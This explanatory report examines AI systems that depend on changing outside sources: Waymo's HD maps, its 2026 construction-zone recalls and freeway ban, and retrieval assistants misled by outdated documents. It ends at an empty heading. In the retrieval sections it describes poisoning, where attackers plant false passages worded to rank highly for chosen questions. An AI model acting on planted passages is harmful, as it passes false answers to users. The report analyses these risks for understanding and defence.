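# AI systems that depend on constantly changing outside sources: outdated, poisoned and silently updated maps, indexes and feeds

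## How AI systems come to depend on outside sources

Many AI systems act on information they do not contain. A robotaxi drives with a road map and notices of closed streets. A company's help assistant answers from the company's documents, and a chatbot with web search answers from the pages it finds. These are all external sources, meaning information outside the AI system that it uses while running. A live feed is an external source that continuously sends new data, such as traffic reports, satellite positioning or news.

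Developers test a system before release, using its sources as they are at the time. The sources keep changing afterwards, often because people with no connection to the developer change them, and this can change the system's behaviour. Two examples, each following a system through one task, show where the dependence arises.

### A robotaxi and its map

An HD (high-definition) map is a road map that records lanes, signs and signals for automated vehicles. Elghazaly, Frank and colleagues, in *High-Definition Maps*, trace the idea to a 2010 planning workshop at Mercedes-Benz in Stuttgart. By their figures, an HD map is precise to less than ten centimetres, compared with five or ten metres for an ordinary digital map. Map makers have no common standard for organising the contents, so the paper uses its own scheme of six layers. The first is a three-dimensional model of the street, typically built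 from camera images and lidar (laser scans that measure distance). The second is a geometric layer of points, lines and polygons. The third, the semantic layer, identifies which points are traffic lights or stop signs, and the fourth, the connectivity layer, records which lanes lead lawfully into which. The fifth holds patterns learned from past drives, such as when roadside parking fills up. The sixth holds current data on congestion, closures and signals, and is in effect a live feed attached to the map.

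Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, makes its own maps. Staff drive sensor-equipped cars down each street, turn the scans into a map with speed limits, lane lines and signals, and test the map before the fleet receives it (Waymo, 2020). Waymo tells its riders that when they order a ride, the software uses this map to plan the route before the trip starts.

An automated vehicle's software must first work out where the car is. Satellite positioning is unreliable in tunnels and between skyscrapers, and Elghazaly and colleagues put the precision the vehicle needs at ten centimetres. So the software matches what the lidar and cameras detect (lane markings, signs, sometimes the whole cloud of laser points) against the same features in the map, and calculates the car's position from how they line up. An error here carries over into every later step.

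The map then helps the software interpret the scene and predict what other road users will do. Waymo gives the example of a car approaching an intersection from the side. The sensors detect the car, and the map shows that it faces a stop sign. The software can therefore expect the car to stop, and can react early if it is going too fast to do so. The map also includes information needed to follow local laws. For example, Waymo maps the marked "safety zones" in San Francisco, where drivers passing a bus stopped near one are limited to 10 mph unless signs there set another rule. The planning stage combines all this information to produce a path. Only the last stage, which turns the path into steering and braking, makes no explicit use of the map.

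Meanwhile the software compares the map with the sensor readings, which is called map change detection. When the two differ, the car can reroute and share the change with Waymo's operations centre and the rest of the fleet, sometimes after the mapping team has checked it. Waymo also wrote in 2020 that its cars can recognise a closure missing from the map. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists Waymo cars that drove past closure signs into planned freeway work zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting on 11 November 2026.

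### An assistant and its document index

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched when the question is asked. For example, an employee might ask a company assistant how much parental leave the company grants. Software has already split the company's documents into passages and converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The passages and their vectors form the retrieval index, which the assistant searches.

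When the question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and scores every passage by how close the two vectors are. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, write the score for a question q and a document d as

s(q, d) = sim(f_Q(q), f_D(d))

where f_Q and f_D are the encoders that produce the vectors and "sim" is a measure of similarity, commonly how nearly the two vectors point in the same direction. The k passages that rank highest are the top-k. In their own experiments Bin Munir and colleagues set k to 50. The software pastes the top-k into the model's prompt along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. An assistant with web search works in much the same way, with a search engine in place of the index.

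That score doesn't depend on whether a passage is true or when it was written. A leave policy withdrawn years ago and the current one cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so they will get nearly the same score. The basic design also doesn't check the passages before the model uses them, which Bin Munir and colleagues regard as a security flaw.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the path from source to answer into six stages: the raw sources, their ingestion into an index, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation, and delivery of the answer together with any later repair. Their main concern is that an outsider can influence the answer without changing the model or the user's question, possibly just by publishing or editing something that the index later takes in.

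### Why builders accept the dependence

A language model's trained knowledge stops growing when training stops. Bin Munir and colleagues add that models invent plausible falsehoods and do badly on specialised facts. If a model uses an external source, a company that changes its leave policy can replace one document, and the next answer can reflect the change without retraining. Xu and colleagues note that a reader can also trace an answer back to the passage behind it.

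Vehicles use maps to extend the range of their sensors. Cameras and lidar cannot see round a corner or through a parked lorry, and they work less well in bad weather. A map does not have these limits, so engineers often call it an extra sensor. Bock (2021) makes this comparison in *Unsettled Issues on HD Mapping Technology for Autonomous Driving and ADAS* and credits maps with saving computation and making the ride safer and more comfortable. The comparison is useful, but unlike a lidar reading, a map shows the street as it was on the day of the survey. Elghazaly and colleagues write that maps, unlike physical sensors, would not fail "if kept accurate, consistent and up-to-date", so a map's reliability depends heavily on its upkeep.

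Operators tend to add more live feeds after something goes wrong. After the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced fleet-wide updates that give the cars specific information about power outages. A camera can detect a dark traffic signal, but it cannot tell whether one signal is broken or the whole district has lost power. The extra information should make the car more decisive at a dark signal, but it is also one more input that can arrive late or be wrong.

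### A notation, and four ways to fail

A little notation keeps the different problems apart. Write the behaviour of a system as

behaviour = f(model, input, K_t)

where K_t is the external source as it stands at time t. For the robotaxi the input is the destination plus the sensor readings, and for the assistant it is the question. Write W_t for the state of the world at time t. The developer ran the tests with K_0, the source as it stood then, in the world W_0.

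The tests are therefore evidence about f(model, input, K_0), while passengers and employees use f(model, input, K_t). Applying the test results to the system in use requires assuming that K_t still matches W_t in the respects that matter for the input, and that the system performs as well on K_t as it did on K_0. The test results support neither assumption, and four kinds of failure follow.

A source is stale when it was once right but no longer matches the world, because it is not updated or is updated too slowly. If the source lags by an interval d, then its content at time t, K_t, describes the earlier world W_(t−d), and the harm depends on how much of importance changed during d. A month's lag matters little for the position of a kerb, but it means that roadworks lasting one night first appear in the source about a month after they have ended.

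An attacker can also poison a source by deliberately placing false or harmful content where an AI system will read it. Poisoning and staleness look the same in the notation, since K_t disagrees with W_t in both cases. But staleness causes errors wherever the world happened to change, whereas an attacker chooses where the errors go and can word a false passage so that it ranks high for a chosen question. Bin Munir and colleagues report from earlier work that five such passages per question can be enough.

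The third failure, a silent behaviour shift, can happen without an error or an attacker. A legitimate update changes the source from K_t to K_t+1, and f(model, input, K_t+1) differs from f(model, input, K_t) in a way that nobody checked. The system's behaviour changes with no new release and no notice. In a RAG system, this can happen because the model receives only the k highest-scoring passages. For example, with k = 3, the model might receive passages that score 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78, the last of which contains an exception for part-time staff. If someone adds an accurate passage that scores 0.80, the passage with the exception drops to fourth place and the model no longer receives it. Part-time staff then start getting a wrong answer, although nobody edited or deleted anything.

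Finally, K_t may be unavailable because a connection drops or a provider's server goes down. Depending on how it was designed, the system may then stop, continue with the last copy it holds (which starts to go stale at once), or work from the model and the input alone. Tests in which K_0 was always available will not have checked this behavior.

Preventing some of these failures makes others worse. An operator who relies on a snapshot, a frozen and dated copy of the source, sets K_t = K_0 permanently. This prevents silent changes and keeps out any poison planted later, but the copy becomes more outdated every day. Taking in every change immediately keeps the lag short, but after each change the operator is running an untested combination of model and source.

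The robotaxi is also better equipped than the assistant to notice when its source is wrong. Its input includes fresh evidence about W_t, because its sensors observe the road that the map describes. The assistant's input is an employee's question, which contains almost no evidence about the leave policy. Its model can compare a retrieved passage with what it learned in training, but that knowledge is frozen and often older than the index. A passage that conflicts with it may therefore be false, or may report something that changed after training.

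In AI research, "world model" usually means a predictive model that a system learns internally and uses to estimate what will happen next, such as where a ball will land. People sometimes also use the phrase for an external store like K_t, which Xu and colleagues call the "knowledge substrate". People other than the model's developer can open and rewrite this store, for instance by editing a web page. They can't change an internal predictive model this way, though it can also be wrong.

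### Owning, buying and merely reading a source

An operator can do more about these problems when it has more control over the source. Waymo owns its maps, so it decides when to resurvey a street, can test a new version before the fleet gets it, and could go back to the old one if the new one caused trouble. A company with an index of its own documents is in a similar position, as long as someone maintains the index.

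Other vehicle makers can buy maps from suppliers such as HERE and TomTom. A buyer can write accuracy and update intervals into the contract and, if the contract allows, test an update before installing it. The supplier still decides what to survey and how to record it. HERE and TomTom each divide their maps into three layers, but the layers differ, so changing supplier takes work. Bock listed the detection of map changes, map updates and safety levels for maps among the issues the industry had yet to settle in 2021.

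An operator that only reads a source has the least control. It can choose whether to read the source and how much weight to give the contents, but it cannot correct an error or insist on notice of a change. The Work Zone Data Exchange, for example, is a common format in which American road agencies publish their roadworks. The U.S. Department of Transportation wants the data to reach automated vehicles as well as human drivers. The U.S. DOT Volpe Center, a federal research centre, oversees a registry of these feeds and channels the data to mapping and navigation companies. It counts 187,000 downloads of the registry since 2020. The City of Austin's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) JSON Feed* (2024) is one such feed. Agencies take part voluntarily, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Work Zone Data Exchange Overview*, so a reader of the feed cannot tell whether a road with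 no entry is open or belongs to an agency that publishes nothing.

Most real systems mix these arrangements. Waymo, for example, owns its map but relies on other people to tell it about many closures in time. Axios Atlanta describes a police procedure under which officers who close a road for long should request a geofence, a virtual boundary that keeps the cars out, or park a patrol car across the road. The reason given in the document is that "Waymo may not be able to recognize crime scene tape across the roadway." An officer must therefore remember to request the geofence before the company can pass the closure on to its cars. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Waymo has since expanded its "Avoid the Area" zone, which its cars stay out of once the company knows of an emergency.

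Waymo also uses outside weather warnings. It told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that National Weather Service alerts are one input to its weather monitoring, and that in the storm that stranded its robotaxis in Atlanta, the streets flooded before any flash flood advisory went out (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Waymo therefore could not have responded sooner by processing alerts faster.

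## Road maps that fall behind the road

After a survey car maps a street, crews repaint lanes, move crosswalks and close ramps for the night, and the map stays wrong until someone corrects it. Robotaxi operators have two main ways to shorten that delay. Their cars can detect changes with their own sensors, or road agencies can announce changes in advance. Waymo uses both methods, but its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026.

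### How often a trip meets an error

Some arithmetic with invented numbers gives a feel for the problem. Suppose each segment of road changes twice a year, and the operator takes three days to correct the map each time. The map of that segment is then wrong for six days in 365:

p = (2 × 3) / 365 ≈ 0.016

That is 1.6% of the time. A trip over n segments avoids every error only if the map is right on all of them. If errors on different segments are independent,

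P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and for a trip of 50 segments this comes to about 56%. A map that is more than 98% correct at any moment therefore still misleads the car somewhere on most trips.

The operator can change only the delay. To reduce the 56% to 5%, it would have to correct the map within about four and a half hours of each change. A one-hour delay would reduce it to about 1%.

The errors are probably not independent, because roadworks tend to cluster along stretches of road. Clustering doesn't change the average number of errors per trip (about 0.8), but it means that fewer trips encounter any errors and the affected trips encounter several.

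Most errors are also harmless. If one change in a hundred could put a car in danger, and the sensors catch 99% of those, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day would meet about 82 dangerous errors a day and the sensors would miss roughly one. This estimate assumes that the sensors fail independently of the map, but at roadworks they probably don't, because the cones, shifted lanes and work lights that make the map wrong also make the scene harder to interpret. If the sensors catch only 90% of dangerous changes there, the fleet would miss about eight a day.

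The formula also works only for changes that last. A ramp that closes for one night reopens long before a correction that takes three days arrives. If the correction goes in anyway, without an end date, cars will start avoiding a ramp that is open. For a closure this short, the car has to rely on its own sensors or on a notice sent beforehand.

### Detecting the change from the car

Map change detection has to compare a map with sensor data that represents the same road in a different form. A crosswalk is a shape with coordinates in the map, but a patch of white stripes in the camera image, which may be worn or half hidden by a van. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, put the two into the same form by drawing the map as a picture, either from above or from the car's viewpoint. They then trained a neural network to judge whether the drawn map agreed with the sensor data for the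 same place.

No public collection of outdated maps existed, so the researchers searched thousands of hours of driving for places where the street had changed since it was mapped. A fleet of automated vehicles had recorded the driving over more than nine months in six North American cities. The dataset has about 1,000 drives, most of them around a minute long, and more than 7.8 million images. Only about 200 of the drives include a real change, such as a new crosswalk or a repainted lane.

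That is too few to train a network on, so Lambert and Hays made their own mismatches by editing the map, which is much easier than altering a street. They started with drives on which the map matched the street, then changed the map, for instance by deleting a crosswalk, adding one, or changing the style of a lane line. Each edit produced a mismatch with a known label, so the real changes could be kept for testing. Networks trained this way generalized to real changes, which Lambert and Hays found somewhat surprising.

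The transfer is probably imperfect, because editing a map leaves the street looking ordinary, while a real change often leaves visible traces such as faded old paint, fresh asphalt or leftover cones. *ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) reported that methods trained on synthetic old maps perform significantly worse on real ones. Training on its dataset, which combines realistic old maps, current maps and sensor data, narrowed the gap. The shortage of realistic examples was therefore still limiting the field four years after the first dataset.

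When errors are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. In the invented map from earlier, 1.6% of the segments are wrong. Suppose the car's detector flags 90% of the wrong segments and 5% of the correct ones. Over 10,000 segments, it flags 148 of the 164 that are wrong and 492 that are correct, so fewer than one alarm in four is real. An operator that changed its map after every alarm would add errors faster than changes to the road do.

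The usual answer is to wait for a second car to confirm the change. If two cars make their mistakes independently, 84% of the alarms that both raise are real. But cars running the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. The second car also has to drive through the changed street. That carries little risk at a repainted crosswalk, but at a closed freeway lane it means sending another car towards the workers.

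### Notices from road agencies

Road agencies normally record a planned closure before it begins. In California, crews register planned work in the state transportation department's lane closure system, then report when the closure is in place, cleared or cancelled. Arizona's transportation department publishes the Phoenix area's weekend freeway closures in advance.

Each entry in the Work Zone Data Exchange, the common format for roadworks records, describes one stretch of roadworks. It gives the location, direction, start and end times, and whether some, all or none of the lanes are closed. An agency can add the status of each lane and whether workers are present. It can also mark whether anyone has verified the start time and position, so that users of the feed can tell a planned closure from a confirmed one. A mapping company downloads the feed at intervals, matches each entry to its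 own map and passes the result to the cars.

Information can get lost at each of these steps. Some agencies publish nothing, and others may leave out the lane-by-lane detail or enter the effect on traffic as unknown. Rain postpones work, and crews start early or finish late. If the feed holds only the planned times, it will be wrong around the start and end of the closure, when crews are setting out or removing cones. The federal registry counts feeds and downloads, but neither measures what share of real closures the feeds contain.

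An incomplete feed is still useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a road has a 2% chance of closing tonight and the feed lists 70% of closures. If the feed lists nothing for that road, the chance of a closure drops to about 0.6%. That helps in choosing a route, but the remaining chance is far too high for a car to ignore a row of cones.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo's record in 2026 is the best public evidence of how well these methods work in service, because American law requires manufacturers to describe safety defects to the federal regulator. The year's first relevant filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo, the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept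 going.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the conditions in which its 3,791 driverless cars could operate. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Changing the maps let Waymo redirect the cars before it had worked out how to make them stop for water, though an outdated map had not caused the failure. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall listed the final remedy as not yet supplied.

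The workaround had limits. SFist (2026) reported that in May the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. Such controls depend on knowing where flooding will occur, and in Atlanta the official warning had come too late.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into "pre-planned freeway construction zones", according to the construction-zone filing with NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off the adjacent lane and entered freeway lanes under construction. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

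On 8 June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars, and it updated their software between 16 and 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also made operational changes to identify planned construction zones and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

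The incursions resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), citing the recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out two events. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the other, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November and the Interstate 280 event to the next day. But KQED, writing on Tuesday 17 November, placed both in the previous week. That would fit the three incidents Waymo lists for 9 November,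 which may involve the same three cars. The date remains unclear, though all the published accounts put three cars in one closure.

The DMV's restriction took effect on 11 November and became public on the 17th. The department called the freeway operations an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones, even after "corrective actions and restrictions" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too, which Potter says included Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

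Waymo filed the November recall on the 19th, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Rivers puts the number at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had no software fix at the time, so it kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

The November incidents show that new recognition software and new procedures for planned closures, together, were not enough to keep the cars out. The rate of entries per mile could still have fallen considerably after the June remedy. The July filing describes 13 entries over 38 days in April and May, and the November documents describe 11 over 40 days, but a fair comparison needs the number of freeway miles in each period, which these accounts do not give. The fleet had grown, the spring figures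 include days when Waymo was restricting freeway driving, and the two recalls define the problem a little differently.

### What better maps could have prevented

In its July filing, Waymo says its cars entered the construction zone because the software failed to recognise it, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. The filing does not list the map or a missing notice as a cause. If the software had recognised the zone and weighed the hazards correctly, the cars would have stayed out whatever their maps contained.

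The maps still matter, because the Phoenix closures were planned. Both 11 and 19 April fell on a weekend, and Arizona publishes lists of weekend closures. If the cars had received a notice that named the right ramps, the route planner could have avoided them, and the software would not have had to read a ramp closure sign. Waymo seems to have reasoned similarly, since its remedy included identifying planned construction zones. These six entries are the clearest case for better closure data.

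It is harder to judge whether a roadworks notice would have helped in the seven Bay Area entries. The cars were already on the freeway, next to the closed lane, and crossed the line of cones. To keep them out of that lane, a notice would have had to identify the lane and where the closure began, precisely enough for the cars to place themselves relative to the cones. Agencies may leave that lane detail out of a feed. A less detailed notice could still have prompted the operator to route cars off that stretch altogether.

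The value of a closure notice also depends on which of Waymo's two causes was at work. A notice helps a lot if the car fails to detect the closure. If the car has detected the cones but moves between them anyway to avoid something else, the notice adds no information. It would then help only if the planning software treated a mapped closure as a firm barrier, which is dangerous when the other hazard is real, such as a lorry drifting into the lane.

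No map or feed could have prevented the Interstate 280 event. The police were running a traffic break, which Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that no one can pass, usually to make a gap in which crews can clear debris or an accident. The closure moves with the patrol car and appears on no schedule. A driver who has never seen a traffic break can tell from the lights and the weaving not to pass. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get by before the police blocked it.

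In its public statement, the DMV did not say whether the Burlingame closure was in a feed or whether Waymo had received a notice of it. The notice may have been missing, it may have arrived without enough detail, or the cars may have had it and not acted on it. Each of these failures would need a different repair.

### Does only the first car meet a surprise?

Brad Templeton, a writer on robotaxis who advised Google's early self-driving project, has long argued that outdated maps are a manageable problem for a connected fleet. The first car to reach a changed street has no warning, but it reports the change, and every later car gets the update. In his view, a larger fleet makes such surprises rarer for each car because more cars share each discovery.

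The argument can be written down. If cars reach the place at an average rate of λ per hour, and a warning takes τ hours to spread after the first car arrives, the expected number of cars that meet the change unprepared is

1 + λτ

If a car comes by every ten minutes and the warning takes twenty minutes (invented numbers again), three cars meet the change without warning. For a new crosswalk, three cars are negligible among the many thousands that will pass over the years, and Templeton's argument holds up well. But only 48 cars come by during an eight-hour closure, so three are 6% of the traffic. A bigger fleet also raises λ, so more cars arrive before the warning does.

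The formula assumes that the first car recognises the change and sends a warning. But Waymo gave failure to recognise the construction zone as one of the causes of the spring entries. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one sends no warning, and may even record an uneventful drive through it. τ then lasts as long as the closure, and all 48 cars arrive unprepared, running the same software and likely to make the same mistake. Human drivers differ from one another, so some of them will notice the sign.

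Burlingame is the only confirmed case of several cars at the same site. Three entered one closure, so the first did not protect the other two. How much this weakens the argument depends on the time between the cars, which the accounts of the incident do not give. If they arrived within a minute of each other, hardly any warning system would have been fast enough. If they were half an hour apart, recognising, reporting or rerouting must have failed.

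The earlier clusters could have been similar, but the July filing gives only a general location for each, Phoenix for the five entries on 19 April and the San Francisco Bay Area for the seven on 18 May. The five cars in Phoenix could have taken the same closed ramp or five different ones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to an interview with a Bay Area couple who said that their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police behind it, which again describes one car. The seven Bay Area entries, all made on one day by passing between cones, suggest a shared site but do not prove it.

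If the sites were different, Templeton's argument would still hold in its narrow form, since each car would have been the first at its own closure. That would be little comfort, however, because the fleet shares the location of a change, and a warning about one closed ramp doesn't help a car recognise the next one a few miles on. The company has to change the software to improve that recognition.

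### Relying less on the map

Some developers think a car should not depend on a detailed map. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2019 that relying on HD maps makes a system brittle because it cannot adapt when the road changes. Wayve, a London company, also builds driving software that works without HD maps. These cars still use an ordinary navigation map to choose a route, but they identify lanes, signs and signals from their sensors as they drive.

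One argument for driving without HD maps is cost, since nobody has to survey every street and keep the survey current. Another is that a car that always reads the road for itself can't rely on a map that has become wrong without anyone noticing. Developers who use HD maps reply that the map covers road beyond the sensors' range and provides a check when the sensors are wrong.

Waymo's recalls don't show which design is safer, because they don't show how often map-light cars make the same mistake. Both sides can cite the recalls, but they support the map-light side less than they might seem to. The cars went wrong where the ordinary map no longer described the road, as critics of maps predict. But the causes given in the July filing are failures of recognition and priorities, which are all a map-light car has to rely on. Without the HD map, the same car would still drive past the same ramp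 sign. The navigation map will also send the car to a closed ramp if it hasn't been updated to show the closure.

Much recent research takes a middle course, in which the software builds its own map from sensor data and uses the old map as a hint. *Mind the map!* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, MapEX, which turns each element of the existing map, such as a lane divider or a road edge, into a starting guess for the network that draws the new map. The network can keep, shift or discard each guess. The researchers tested MapEX with minimal maps, maps with added position errors, and outdated maps. With the position errors, it scored 38% better on a standard set of recorded drives than the same underlying detector without a map, so a map with inaccurate positions can evidently still be useful.

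It is hard to decide how far to trust the detector. In the invented example, a single alarm meant only a 23% chance that the map was wrong, so a system that picks the likelier explanation would keep relying on the map. That is sensible for a repainted lane line, but for a closed lane with people working in it, 23% is a very high risk, and the car should slow down even though the map is probably right.

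Waymo's June software did include a rule of this sort, which slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Such a rule works only if the car detects some sign of construction. A map that shows a lane as open is also weak evidence about whether the lane is closed tonight, because its makers never recorded temporary closures. A system that relied on the old map for where the lanes run, but gave it almost no weight on temporary closures, would avoid one way of being misled, though it would still have to recognise the cones.

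## Outdated documents that override correct answers

An assistant that answers from documents can treat an old page as current because it has no check like that of a robotaxi, which can detect the cones in front of it even when its map is outdated. In a 2025 test of AI assistants by public broadcasters, Microsoft's Copilot told a tester who asked about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and its source was a BBC article from 2006, according to Gizmodo. In the same test, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had replaced him (RNZ, 2025). That error could have come from an old page or from the models' training.

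An outdated page can do more harm than a missing one, because the model may repeat the page's outdated claim when it would have answered correctly without the page.

### Why similarity cannot tell old from new

Like the two leave policies described earlier, an outdated passage and its replacement usually get nearly the same similarity score. A more precise measure of similarity wouldn't fix this, because the text often doesn't show whether it still applies. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that a legal rule starts and stops applying because of events outside its wording. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, under which courts deferred to federal agencies, but the text of the decision didn't change. An outdated law may even match a question better than the act that amends it, because the amending act is short and states only what changes.

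Many systems pass the retrieved passages through a re-ranker, a second model that reads each one alongside the question and reorders them. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on 7,316 questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one right passage and fifty wrong ones from Wikipedia, all with timestamps. Some wrong passages were outdated, and others were current but didn't contain the answer. Of the wrong passages that a re-ranker placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated, depending on the re-ranker and the wording of the question. That share partly depends on how many outdated passages were in the pool. Still, the re-ranker with the best average results had one of the highest shares, so its remaining mistakes were mostly about time rather than topic.

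### When a passage contradicts the model's training

Early experiments gave conflicting results about whether a model follows its training or the document it is given. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in a passage, and models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluently written counter-evidence, and models followed it 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. If that is right, outdated documents are a hard case, because they are usually coherent and well written, and were once true.

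Models are also more likely to adopt a false answer from a retrieved passage when they have not learned the correct one. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested models with passages written to support false answers to 3,629 questions about news events. When the prompt allowed it to use both the passage and its own knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 43% of events before its training cutoff and 92% of later ones. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 34% and 81%. A model that has not learned about an event has little basis for rejecting a plausible passage about it, and recent events are a main reason for using retrieval.

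Lai and Huang then tried a prompt that told the model to check whether the passage was reliable and either answer from it or decline. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer about older events more often, 75% of the time, and o4-mini 87%. The prompt made the passage the only permitted source of an answer. Even when the passage was true, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 63%, mostly because it declined to answer.

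A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the lost answers on older events, with almost no loss when the passage was true. But favoring the model's own knowledge can't be a general rule, because that knowledge goes out of date too. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on amended law, GPT-5 did best without documents but averaged only 35%.

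### The stale-document study

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested recommendations that had once been correct, whereas Lai and Huang's passages were false from the start. Despite the paper's title, nobody planted the outdated advice. The study covers 317 reversals collected from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one medical example, doctors routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, but the guidance later changed.

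Each item has a question, a current answer and a superseded answer. The researchers first asked the question without any document and kept only the items that the model answered correctly. They then added one outdated document and asked again. They counted an answer as flipped if it was no longer correct, including if it was unclear. The "document" was a single line giving a year and the old recommendation, so the study doesn't show how models treat a full guideline, which might be more persuasive or contain more signs of its age.

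The study's best-known figures come from two small open models and from medicine alone. The outdated line flipped 16 of 53 usable items (30%) for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 19 of 51 (37%) for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the flips to 35 of 53 for Llama (66%) and 38 of 51 for Qwen (75%). In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

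The higher figures partly measure how well the models follow instructions, since the prompt told them to prefer the document. Operators have good reason to include such an instruction, because it helps a model use news that wasn't in its training data. The lower figures are a better guide to what the models do by default.

The models followed both outdated and current documents. When the researchers supplied the current recommendation instead of the outdated one, with the same instruction, the models lost none of their correct answers. Four of the six models in this test gave the current answer on all 87 medical items, and the other two on 86.

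The comparison across subjects used the instruction to follow the document and labelled the outdated line "most current". The table shows how many previously correct answers became wrong.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
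| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |

The larger models were no safer overall, and in medicine they did worse. The false label probably matters little here, because it made no detectable difference in a separate medical test when the instruction was present. Outside medicine, with a neutral label and no instruction, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 15% to 17% of items and Qwen2.5-7B on 29% to 44%.

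### The test that changed only the date

An outdated document and a current one differ in content, so comparing a model's answers to each doesn't show whether it takes time into account. Ahmed and colleagues therefore picked 50 reversals for which an official source shows when the old recommendation lapsed. They gave the model the same old document and question twice, changing only the question's stated date, which fell before the lapse in one case and after it in the other. A model that tracks validity should give the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

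The date made little difference. It made the old answer less common by 12 percentage points in Qwen2.5-72B and 14 in Llama-3.1-70B, and by only 6 and 4 points in the small versions. When the researchers added a statement of when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on all 50 items. Llama-3.1-70B switched on 47 when the statement was in prose and on all 50 when it was in a small table. The small models improved much less, with differences of 18 to 42 points.

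The models may fail partly because they lack information. The date of a question shows how old the document is, but not whether anyone has replaced it. Many five-year-old recommendations still hold, so a model with no information about the reversal has no basis for rejecting the old one. Once the prompt states the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The researchers found that the components of the large models that carried the effect also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, which fits this explanation.

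A model's ability to label a document as outdated does not protect its answer either. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B classified all 87 outdated medical lines as superseded, including the 35 that flipped its answers under the follow instruction. But it also classified 39 of the 87 current lines as superseded, so its label was an unreliable sign that a line was outdated.

### Old and new passages together

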